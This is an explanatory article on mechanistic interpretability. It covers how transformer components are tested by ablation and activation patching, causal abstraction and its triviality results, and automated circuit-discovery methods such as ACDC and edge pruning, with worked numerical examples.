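# Finding known algorithms inside trained neural networks and replacing them with code

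## Background: how networks compute and how their parts are tested

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. People design the form of the function and the procedure that adjusts the numbers, but they don't choose the numbers themselves or specify how the finished network should reach its answers. Researchers have nonetheless found parts of trained networks that do things a programmer would recognise, such as copying an earlier word, counting, sorting a list, or adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that looks for such computations. Some researchers in the field also write the computation out as ordinary code and, in a few cases, run the code in place of the learned part.

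### Weights, activations and training

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds the results, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The output is called the neuron's activation. The most common function in textbooks, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With weights 3 and −4, the inputs 2 and 1 give 6 − 4 = 2, so the activation is 2. The inputs 1 and 2 give 3 − 8 = −5, so the activation is 0. Neurons working side by side form a layer, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. The activations change with the network's input, while the weights stay fixed.

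Training adjusts a network's weights, which start out random. The training procedure runs the network on examples and measures how wrong the outputs are with a single number called the loss. It then works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats the process many times. The procedure is not designed to produce weights that a person could read.

### The transformer

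Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Much of the vocabulary for analyzing the internals of transformers comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

Each token enters as a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Every layer computes something from the vector at that position and adds the result to it. The running sum is called the residual stream. At the end, a final multiplication turns the sum into a score, or logit, for each possible next token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Because layers only add to the stream, a researcher can estimate how much any one part contributed to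 the score of a token such as "Rome" (ignoring a rescaling step that slightly complicates the sums).

Two kinds of part do the adding. Attention heads move information between positions. For position $i$, a head multiplies the residual stream vector $x_i$ by a matrix to get a query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$. For each position $j$ up to and including $i$ it computes a key, $k_j = W_K x_j$, and a value, $v_j = W_V x_j$. The match between query and key decides how much weight position $j$ receives:

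$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j(q_i \cdot k_j) = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_m}}$$

The head then adds $W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ to the stream at position $i$. If three positions have match scores of 3, 0 and 0, the softmax gives them about 91, 4.5 and 4.5 per cent of the weight. Working models also divide the match scores by a constant before the softmax.

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that the formula separates into two halves: $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine which tokens a head attends to, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies from them. If a head always attends to the previous token, its attention pattern $A$ is a grid with ones just below the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. One line of code could produce that grid, which is why attention patterns are a natural place to try surrogates, programs that stand in for learned components.

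The other kind of part is the feed-forward layer, also called an MLP, which works on each position separately and typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). In many recent models, the activation is the product of two weighted sums, one of which first goes through a smoother variant of ReLU. The activation can therefore be negative, in which case the neuron subtracts a multiple of its vector.

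### Components, features and circuits

A component is any part of a trained network that researchers study as a unit, such as a neuron, an attention head, a layer, or a set of weights spread across several of these. A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers treat as one variable. It is usually a direction in a layer's activations, a weighted mixture of neurons. A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that produce a particular behaviour.

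The last two terms go back to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), a paper on image recognition. It describes a family of neurons in the vision network InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines, each at its own angle. Each neuron has strong positive weights from earlier, cruder curve detectors, and these weights are arranged along a curve. After working out how the detectors functioned, the team set all the weights of a new version by hand, and the handmade detectors behaved much like the learned ones. This was a small replacement experiment, although it replaced the learned weights with handmade weights rather than a program.

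"Feature" is the least well defined of these terms. In a 2022 note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah considers several definitions and finds fault with each. Defining a feature as a property that people can name excludes anything a network represents that people have no word for. If a feature is any function of the input, then "car or cat" is as good a feature as "car". The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) still lists the definition as an open question.

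The difficulty is practical as well, because one neuron may serve several features. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation has been superposition: a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, provided that few of them are active at once. Take a layer with two neurons and three features. Perpendicular directions run out after two, but three directions can sit 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, measuring along its direction gives 1, and measuring along either of the others gives −0.5, which a ReLU sets to zero. All three features fit and nothing goes wrong. When two are active together, each one reads 0.5 where it should read 1. So the network gains room and pays with occasional errors, which is a good trade if the features rarely coincide. Each neuron in such a layer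 takes part in more than one feature, and no neuron on its own has a clean meaning. (A neuron can serve several features without any such crowding. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the case of perpendicular features that happen not to line up with the neurons.)

Researchers disagree about how much superposition real networks contain. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that the best-known examples, including the one in *Zoom In*, were misread. It estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job when positive and negative activations are treated separately, though Cammarata notes that the figure depends on what counts as a single job. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the stream rather than what activates them.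 It finds that neurons add two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer.

The residual stream may still be compressed. Elhage and colleagues calculated that halfway through a 50-layer model, the number of neurons that have written into the stream is about a hundred times the number of dimensions it has. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compression in the stream, where space is short, but not in the neurons, where the interference would do too much harm. If that is right, neurons are better units of study than most of the field assumed for several years, but a variable passing between layers may still be hard to isolate.

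### Ablation and activation patching

Looking at what makes a component active shows a correlation. To learn whether the network uses the component, researchers interfere with it.

The simpler test is ablation, which removes the component's contribution to see what changes. Suppose a model's logit for the right answer is 2.5 higher than its logit for the nearest rival, with one attention head contributing 3.0 to that difference and everything else −0.5. Setting the head's output to zero leaves −0.5, so the model gets the answer wrong. If the head contributes 2.0 on average across texts, replacing its output with that average leaves 1.5, and the model still gets the answer right. Only 1.0 of the head's 3.0 depended on this particular input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, slightly prefer the average because an activation of zero has no special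 meaning in the network.

Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. Some models contain backup heads, which contribute little until another head fails and then take over most of its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70 per cent of the drop. In the example above, a backup that strong would restore 2.1 of the 3.0 points, so the experimenter who zeroed the head would see a drop of only 0.9.

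The same test works on many components at once. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, zeroed the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in one language model's expert layers (sub-layers among which the model divides its tokens). They chose the activations separately for each input, and the loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, counted how many neurons 23 open models needed to keep the rise in loss to the same level. As Gemma 3 models get larger, the share of neurons needed per token falls from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

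Activation patching is a more precise test than deleting a value. The experimenter overwrites the value with the one the same component had on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Say the model favours "Rome" over "Paris" by 4 points on the first and "Paris" over "Rome" by 4 points on the second. The experimenter runs the Louvre prompt and saves the output of one feed-forward layer, then runs the Colosseum prompt with the saved output pasted in. If the preference shifts from 4 points for "Rome" to 2 points for "Paris", the patch has moved it 6 points out of a possible 8, and that layer carries much of the information about which landmark it is. Both prompts are in English and about a famous building, so patching the parts that deal with English or with buildings hardly changes the preference. When the same operation is used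 to test whether a component carries a particular variable of a proposed algorithm, it is usually called an interchange intervention.

The result of a patch can depend on its direction. Suppose component C is active only if A and B both are. On the clean prompt both are active, and on the corrupted prompt neither is. Pasting the clean value of A into the corrupted run has no effect on C, because B is still off. Pasting the corrupted value of A into the clean run switches C off. If C needs only one of the two, the first patch switches C on and the second has no effect. Pasting in clean values shows what is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and pasting in corrupted values shows what is necessary to keep it. An experimenter who tries only one direction, one component at a time, can miss part of a circuit.

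Patching also can't reveal how a network processes what the two prompts have in common. Swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a sentence about who leads which country finds the parts that distinguish the two leaders but misses any part that registers that the answer should be a country. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic worry. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon, and it warns that interpretability methods, including causal ones, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. An untrained network is therefore a useful control, and a finding is more convincing if it outperforms a specific rival explanation.

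Perplexity and KL divergence are two common measures of damage across a whole body of text. Perplexity is the exponential of a language model's average loss per token, so a perplexity of 10 is equivalent, on average, to picking evenly among ten tokens. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities $q$ departs from another set $p$. It is the sum of $p \log(p/q)$ over all possible tokens, and is zero only when the two sets are identical.

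Loss and KL divergence both need careful interpretation. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 multiplies perplexity by the same factor as a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, but Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, points out that the first is much worse, because the last few tenths of improvement are the hardest for a model to gain. Bushnaq adds that the same KL divergence probably means a large model has lost far more of its internal structure than a small one, since a few surviving circuits are enough to predict the common tokens. A replacement part can score well on either measure and still fail to do most of what the original did.

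### The comparison with compiled programs

Researchers often describe this work as reverse engineering. When a programmer's source code is compiled, the result is a binary, a file of machine instructions without names or comments, and a reverse engineer tries to recover readable code from it. Neel Nanda, interviewed on the podcast AXRP in 2023, offered this as the starting point for explaining the field. Olah worked out the correspondence in detail:

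| Compiled program | Trained network |
|---|---|
| Binary | Weights |
| Processor that runs it | Architecture, such as the transformer |
| Contents of memory | Activations |
| Variable, or place in memory | Neuron or feature direction |

The comparison between networks and programs holds up well in some respects. A large program has far too many possible inputs for anyone to understand it by listing its outputs, but its code is a finite description that covers them all. A network's weights are also a finite description of what it does on every input. Patching an activation is much like pausing a program in a debugger, changing a variable and letting it continue. Superposition roughly corresponds to packing unrelated data into the same byte.

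But networks differ from compiled programs in at least three ways. First, a processor's manual defines what an instruction such as "compare" or "jump" does wherever it occurs. A network has only multiplications, additions and a few fixed functions, and whether some group of them amounts to a comparison depends on the weights and on the inputs the network actually receives. Second, networks have no function boundaries, whereas compiled code usually keeps traces of where one routine stops and another starts. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that networks do not divide naturally into neurons, heads or layers, and *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) argues that researchers have yet to settle what separates one circuit from the next. Third, a network's values are approximate. A program's counter can hold exactly 3, but a network's counter, if it has one, is a length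 along some direction, near 3 on most inputs and disturbed by other information represented in the same space. An algorithm recovered from a network will therefore tend to match it closely but not perfectly, and researchers have to decide how to interpret the behavior the algorithm does not explain.

Researchers are still far from being able to read a whole large model in this way. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team at Anthropic, which long aimed mainly at full understanding, has moved much of its effort to nearer-term safety work. Recovering the computation in one part is a smaller job, and it raises three questions. The first is whether researchers can find parts that actually carry out a known algorithm, given that nothing in the network marks where they begin and end. The second is whether anyone must know what the variables inside such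 a part stand for. Olah holds that a line like `y = x + 5` means nothing until one knows what x and y are, though he grants that their meaning comes from how the rest of the program uses them. The third is whether, once someone has written the part out as code, others can check it or run it in the network's place, as they would with any other software.

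## When a network counts as carrying out a given algorithm

Two programs can give the same answers by different steps. To add three numbers, one program might compute a + b and then add c, another might start with b + c, and a third might look up the total in a table. All three agree on every input in the table. A network implements an algorithm if it goes through the algorithm's steps, which is a stronger claim than that their answers agree. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make the same distinction in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, calling an explanation behaviourally faithful if it produces the model's outputs and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. The difference matters most for inputs nobody has tried, because someone who knows that a network adds can predict its output for new numbers, while a table has no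 entries outside its range.

### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is the most developed test for implementation. Researchers write the proposed algorithm down as a set of named variables, each computed from earlier ones. They choose an alignment map, which specifies the activity in the network that corresponds to each variable. Then they check that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect on the output as changing the matching activity in the network. The usual change is an interchange intervention, here from a source input into the run on a base input. If $A$ is the algorithm, $S$ one of its variables, $N$ the network and $h$ the activity matched to $S$, the requirement is that for every base input $x$ and source input $x'$

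$$N(x;\ h \leftarrow h(x')) = A(x;\ S \leftarrow S(x'))$$

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) uses the example of a network that adds three numbers. Suppose the proposed algorithm computes S = a + b and then outputs S + c. It outputs 6 on the base input 1, 2, 3, and S is 9 on the source input 4, 5, 7. Replacing S in the base run with 9 gives 9 + 3 = 12, so a network that implements the algorithm should also output 12 when the matching activity is copied from its source run into its base run. An output of 6 would mean that the activity had no influence on the answer, and 16 would mean that it carried the source's whole total. An output of 13 would be expected if the activity carried b + c, because 1 + (5 + 7) = 13.

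One swap proves little. With single digits there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million pairs of base and source, so experimenters usually test a sample. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of swaps on which network and algorithm agree. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) notes that complex networks rarely score 100 per cent, and treats implementation as a matter of degree: the higher the score, the safer it is to reason about the algorithm instead of the network. (The score needs a baseline. If the only possible answers are yes and no, guessing gets about half the swaps right.)

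The variable S can be spread across several neurons. Suppose the adding network has two hidden activations, $h_1 = 3S + 2c$ and $h_2 = 2S + c$, and outputs $h_1 - h_2$. The activations are 15 and 9 on the base input, and 41 and 25 on the source. Pasting in $h_1$ alone gives 41 − 9 = 32, and pasting in $h_2$ alone gives 15 − 25 = −10, so neither neuron is S. Since $S = 2h_2 - h_1$ and $c = 2h_1 - 3h_2$, an experimenter can convert the two activations into S and c, replace S with its source value, 9, and convert back. The activations become 33 and 21, and the output is 12. The test would fail for b + c, which no conversion could find in this layer, because the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 2, 1, 3 produce identical activations although b + c is 5 for the first and 4 for the second.

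*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) turns the procedure into a definition. A system implements an algorithm if someone can recode the system's state reversibly and then sort the recoded variables into groups, one for each variable of the algorithm, so that interventions on each group agree with interventions on the corresponding variable. The definition includes the grouping because agreement under interventions does not by itself determine where in the network each variable is, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out.

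The main example comes from psychology. The input is two pairs of objects, and the right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. The proposed algorithm computes two intermediate variables, whether the first pair matches and whether the second does, and then compares them. In a network trained on this task, researchers found no set of neurons that behaved like either variable, but both appeared after a rotation of one layer's activations. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, the method for finding such rotations. It trains the rotation, without changing the network, until swapping parts of the rotated activations between inputs produces the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

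A trained alignment map is a second learned object, and it may do some of the work that the experimenter credits to the network.

### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under five assumptions, this definition counts every network that solves a task as implementing every algorithm for that task if the recoding can be arbitrarily complicated.

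The assumptions are fairly mild. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts and digital images are. The network must give correct answers and be large enough for the algorithm's variables to fit in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer. For every layer, each possible output must be reachable from some pattern of activations in that layer. Finally, no two inputs may produce the same activations in any layer. The little adding network breaks this assumption, which is why b + c could not be found in it. The team proved that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy it, ignoring the rounding of numbers in real computers.

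The proof relies on there being far more real numbers than inputs. Countably many inputs can produce only countably many activation patterns, so a map can give each pattern coordinates such that any single coordinate identifies the whole input. One coordinate is labelled S. It contains enough information to work out a + b, but it would have served equally well under any other label. Now the experimenter moves the S coordinate from the run on 4, 5, 7 into the run on 1, 2, 3. The result mixes coordinates from two inputs, which never happens in an ordinary run, so the map's designer is free to translate it back into any unused activation pattern and chooses one that makes the network output 12. There are uncountably many such patterns, so one is always available. The map's designer does the sum 9 + 3, and the network only has to be able to output 12 for some activation pattern.

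Sutter and colleagues also trained maps of increasing complexity, since a proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it. They used a network with three layers of 16 neurons on the matching-pairs task. When the map was a rotation, accuracy for the two-comparison algorithm fell substantially in the last layer, which seemed to show where the network kept the intermediate results. With a flexible non-linear map, accuracy was close to the maximum in every layer. The same kind of map reached more than 80 per cent accuracy on a network with random weights.

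The language-model results are harder to dismiss. Sutter and colleagues tested four Pythia models on completing sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. Only the two larger models (160 million and 410 million parameters) ever learned the task. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. The researchers could align it with all four models, and the alignment was perfect when the weights were still random. The largest model began to do the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer alignment map scored almost perfectly on it throughout training. Since the method found the algorithm equally well before and after the model learned the task, it doesn't measure what the model learned.

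One proposed algorithm for the matching-pairs task copied the first object into a variable, and none of the maps, however flexible, scored much above 50 per cent on it. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but the team's further experiments suggested that their map was too small to express it. The non-linear map for the name task also failed when the training and test sentences used different names, because it had learned something specific to the training names.

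### Putnam's rock and Chalmers' reply

Philosophers had reached a similar conclusion decades earlier. According to Shagrir, Hilary Putnam argued in the appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. John Searle made the related claim that the wall behind him implemented the word processor WordStar.

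This works because the mapping is chosen after the fact. For example, an automaton might pass through the states A, B, A, B. A rock warming in the sun is in a slightly different physical condition at each of four moments. If we define A as "the condition at the first or third moment" and B as "the condition at the second or fourth", the rock has run the automaton.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that implementing an automaton requires much more than this. The rock matches one run, but it would also have to make the right transitions in runs that never happened. Chalmers also proposed describing computations by automata whose state is a list of values. A system implements such an automaton only if it has a separate part for each value and the parts influence each other as the rules require. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*,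 answered with a more modest version of Putnam's claim, that over a limited period any open system goes through the states of one particular run.

Causal abstraction already includes both of Chalmers' requirements. An interchange intervention tests a run that would not otherwise have happened, and each variable has its own group of recoded activations. The maps in Sutter's theorem satisfy both requirements anyway, which is why Geiger and colleagues describe the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument. The weak point is the definition of a part, because requiring separate parts rules out very little if any reversible recoding of a system's state can produce them. But the theorem is narrower than Putnam's claim in one way, since it covers only networks that already solve the task and so does not apply to rocks.

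### How many explanations fit one small network

The problem can arise even without elaborate maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found it in a network small enough to search exhaustively, using maps that assigned ordinary groups of neurons to logic gates.

The network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR has many equivalent formulas, including "A or B, but not both" and "A and not B, or B and not A". These formulas always give the same output, but their intermediate values can differ. For example, when both inputs are 1, "A or B" is 1, while "A and not B" and "B and not A" are both 0. It is therefore reasonable to ask which formula the network uses.

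The team tried to answer in two ways. Starting from the network, they listed every circuit that computed XOR perfectly after they deleted the rest, and found 85. For each circuit they counted the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates consistently with the activations. The average was 535.8, for a total of 45,543 interpretations. Starting from the algorithm, they took two candidate formulas and looked for places in the network where each would pass every interchange intervention. There were 159, and both formulas were among them. (At this depth there are 56 formulas to choose from, and they tried only two.)

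Larger networks were more ambiguous. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

These totals overstate the confusion somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same formula in different neurons, so a redundant neuron can multiply the total without raising any doubt about the algorithm. It is also well known that such alignments are not unique; *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats this as a general property of alignment maps. XOR is also an unusually weak test, because its four clean inputs give only 16 pairs of base and source, so a proposed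 algorithm has few chances to fail. Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, which suggests that networks with more tasks allow fewer alternatives. However the totals are counted, though, two formulas with different intermediate steps passed the same test perfectly in the same network. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

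### Simple maps, new inputs and simple algorithms

The obvious fix is to allow only simple alignment maps, usually linear ones. The next layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums, so it can easily use a variable that lies along a direction. The Pythia experiments also support the restriction. The eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training, while the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's ability at the task. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but admitted that they could not turn the intuition into a formal argument.

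The drawback of a linear map is that it will miss anything the network stores non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, in which a vector's direction encodes a symbol's identity and the vector's length encodes the symbol's position in the sequence. In 2025 they knew of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, though this may partly reflect where people have looked.

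Linear maps can also create the appearance of a variable, and *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can be done by joining two unrelated directions. Suppose a model has an activation g that is −1 for "the man" and +1 for "the woman", and that no later layer uses it. Another activation, n, controls the verb, and the model produces "are" if n is positive and "is" if it is negative. Both phrases are singular, so n is −1 for both. Recoding the pair (g, n) as (g, n − g), which is linear and reversible, turns "the man" into (−1, 0) and "the woman" into (1, −2). Replacing the first coordinate of "the man" with that of "the woman" gives (1, 0). Converting back gives g = 1 and n = 0 + 1 = 1, so the model produces "the man … are". The interchange test therefore wrongly indicates that the model uses gender to choose the verb.

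Sutter and colleagues obtained this result in the language model Pythia-1b, with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They then found a less absurd case in Llama 3.1 8B, which adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 per cent accuracy. An established benchmark had suggested that the model might carry the one as people do. If it does, replacing the carry variable in 27 + 64 with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Their map reliably produced this effect. But the model could evidently add without the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found, because deleting it lowered accuracy only to 98.8 per cent, compared with an average of 99.12 per cent when they deleted random subspaces of the same size.

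The small drop is strong evidence but not conclusive, because other components can compensate for a missing one, as backup heads do. The geometry supports the same conclusion. In the carry and gender examples, the direction that separated the inputs was perpendicular to the direction that changed the output, whereas in genuine subject-verb agreement the two could coincide, so comparing them offers a practical check. Plain rotations were much worse at producing these illusions, although the team proved that they can do so under stricter conditions.

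Another repair is to test an alignment on new inputs, and Geiger and colleagues rely mainly on this one. They accept that a network may implement any number of algorithms in the minimal sense, since each alignment gives the experimenter a way of controlling the output, but they deny that every such alignment explains anything. If a child passes the matching-pairs test with shapes and faces by comparing the two comparisons, the child should also pass it with arrows. An alignment that reflects how a network works should likewise hold for inputs that weren't used to find it. They cite work in which variables located with linear methods helped to predict whether a language model would handle variants of a task, such as a price comparison that switches to Turkish lira.

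The non-linear map failed on unfamiliar names, which shows that the test can expose a bad alignment. But the inputs have to be new in a relevant way. The gender map passed on held-out sentences because those sentences had the same two directions in the same arrangement.

Simplicity is the weakest of the three repairs when used alone. Méloux and colleagues question why an explanation should be rejected for having one more node than a completely different one, and report that neither simplicity nor sparsity singled out one explanation in their experiments. Geiger and colleagues are more hopeful, because there is evidence that training favours solutions with short descriptions. But it is unclear how to weigh a simpler algorithm against a more complicated map. Researchers faced the same trade-off in an older debate about how powerful a classifier they should use to read information out of a network,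 and never settled it.

Some researchers may not need a unique answer. Méloux and colleagues mention classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the same motions and physicists use whichever suits the problem. Accepting more than one description works for predicting or steering a network, but less well for checking a recovered program for mistakes, because the network might not depend on the program's intermediate steps. For such checking, a claim of implementation should at least specify which maps were allowed, and the alignment should fail on an untrained network, hold when the kind of input changes, and involve activity that the network needs.

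### Identifying an algorithm by how the network learns

Interchange interventions cannot distinguish some pairs of algorithms. For example, 2x + 2 doubles the input and then adds 2, while 2(x + 1) adds 1 and then doubles. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 3, the intermediate value from the source is 6 under the first formula and 4 under the second, but the output after the swap is 8 under both. Everything passes through a single intermediate variable, so swapping its value always produces the source's answer.

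Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, proposed identifying a network's algorithm by what the network learns most easily next. A network that computes 2x + 2 can learn 4x + 2 by changing one number, while a network that computes 2(x + 1) must change two, to get 4(x + ½). The reverse is true for 4x + 4. So if a network learns 4x + 2 faster than 4x + 4, its algorithm is more like 2x + 2, and if it learns 4x + 4 faster, its algorithm is more like 2(x + 1). A network that had only memorised its answers would have to change each one separately, so it should learn neither faster. Morrison intends this as a definition of implementation, not just a measurement, which makes it a rival to causal abstraction.

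Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters (2025), in *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, tested this method on 100 small networks, all trained to output 2x + 2. They retrained each network on six pairs of new mappings and assigned it an algorithm if the difference in learning speed matched that algorithm's prediction on at least five pairs. They assigned 2x + 2 to 13 networks, 2(x + 1) to 54 and neither to 33. If the result for each pair had been random, they would have expected to classify about 22 networks rather than 67.

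They repeated the experiment with image classifiers to test whether a network detected two shapes that belonged together with one joint detector or with two separate ones. A network with separate detectors should learn a new grouping of the shapes more easily. Among 60 networks trained on flat shapes, the method found 29 with joint detectors and 24 with separate ones. Among those trained on pictures of solid objects, it found 20 with joint detectors and 36 with separate ones. These differences did not show up in performance, and showed up at most faintly in comparisons of activations and weights. In the arithmetic networks, a simple decoder could read both 2x and x + 1 perfectly from every layer, as expected, since each is a linear function of the other.

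So networks with the same outputs do differ systematically in what they learn fastest, but this does not establish that they differ in their algorithms. Morrison and colleagues write that, if matching parts are the standard, current methods give no reason to think that the networks implement the algorithms the learning test assigns to them. They illustrate the problem with a tiny handmade network whose parts plainly compute 2x + 2. Under ordinary training, it learned 4x + 2 faster than 4x + 4. Adding a penalty that drew its weights towards each other reversed the order. By the learning test, then, whether the same weights implement 2x + 2 or 2(x + 1) depends on how the network is trained next.

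Morrison accepts that consequence, but it is awkward for anyone who wants to replace a component of a finished network with code, because a network with fixed weights computes the same thing however it might have been trained further. The learning test is better suited to predicting what more training will do, which Geiger and colleagues also want from a good explanation. The test requires a network that can still learn, and Morrison and colleagues note that retraining the largest language models might take too much data to be practical.

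## Methods for finding the parts that carry out a computation

An interchange intervention needs a proposed algorithm and a place in the network to test it. Researchers can start with either one. In a top-down search, they write down candidate algorithms and then look for activity that matches the algorithms' variables, for example with distributed alignment search. In a bottom-up search, they isolate the components that matter for some behaviour and then try to work out what those components compute.

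*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes the main difficulty with top-down and bottom-up searches. In a top-down search, software can align a candidate algorithm with the network, but people have to propose the candidates, and for a complicated task they may have no plausible ones. The search will miss a procedure nobody has thought of, and it may seem to succeed with a wrong candidate, since a flexible enough alignment map fits any algorithm. A bottom-up search needs no guess about the algorithm, but someone still has to interpret the parts and connections it finds, usually by hand. It can also miss backup heads and any other parts that the chosen inputs don't activate. Neither kind of search guarantees a unique answer, as the XOR networks showed.

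### Removing edges from a graph

Most bottom-up searches treat the network as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and feed-forward layers, and an edge runs from each node to every later node that takes its output as input. Each node adds its output to the residual stream, which carries it to later layers, so an edge can skip many layers. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model that researchers often use for such studies, has about 32,000 edges at this level of detail.

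Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for the edges that matter. One of their test cases was the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small tends to complete with a number above 17. The experimenter supplies a set of such prompts and a corrupted version of each, here one whose starting year rules out almost no endings. The algorithm, ACDC, then works as follows:

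1. Start with the whole graph and visit the nodes in order from the output back to the input.
2. At each node, take one incoming edge and replace the value it carries with the value from the corrupted prompt.
3. Measure how much further the graph's predictions now are from the full network's, using KL divergence.
4. If the increase is smaller than a chosen threshold $\tau$, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise put it back, and go on to the next edge.

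With $G$ for the full network and $H$ for what is left of the graph, the rule is to delete edge $e$ if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H \setminus e) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

Suppose $\tau$ is 0.05 and the divergence has reached 0.10. ACDC removes an edge if doing so raises the divergence to 0.12, but keeps it if doing so raises the divergence to 0.30. After a removal that raises it to 0.12, the next comparison starts from 0.12, so small increases can add up to a large one. On the war prompts, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. These edges covered all five types of component in the handmade circuit.

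The procedure is greedy, so when two edges carry the same information, ACDC removes whichever it tests first because that edge looks unnecessary, and the other then looks essential. Conmy and colleagues report one case in which the order of testing changed the result. Results also depend on the replacement values. On two tiny transformers that a compiler had produced from known programs, ACDC did poorly with values from corrupted inputs but recovered the circuits perfectly with zeros.

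Testing one edge at a time is also slow, and a model with 13 billion parameters can have 3.88 million edges. A faster method, edge attribution patching, estimates the importance of every edge at once from gradients, but the estimates are rough and ignore which other edges are present. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, instead gave every edge a trainable gate, $z_{ji}$, between 0 and 1. Component $i$ receives

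$$\sum_{j<i} \big( z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j \big)$$

where $y_j$ is the output of component $j$ on the real prompt and $\tilde{y}_j$ is its output on the corrupted one. A gate at 1 leaves the edge intact and a gate at 0 cuts it. Training leaves the network's weights alone and adjusts only the gates, to minimise

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{network}} \,\|\, p_{\text{circuit}}) + \lambda_1 (t - s) + \lambda_2 (t - s)^2$$

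Here $s$ is the share of edges removed and $t$ is the target share. The first term penalises a circuit whose predictions differ from the network's, and the other two penalise keeping too many edges. At the end, gates above a cut-off such as 0.5 become 1 and the rest become 0.

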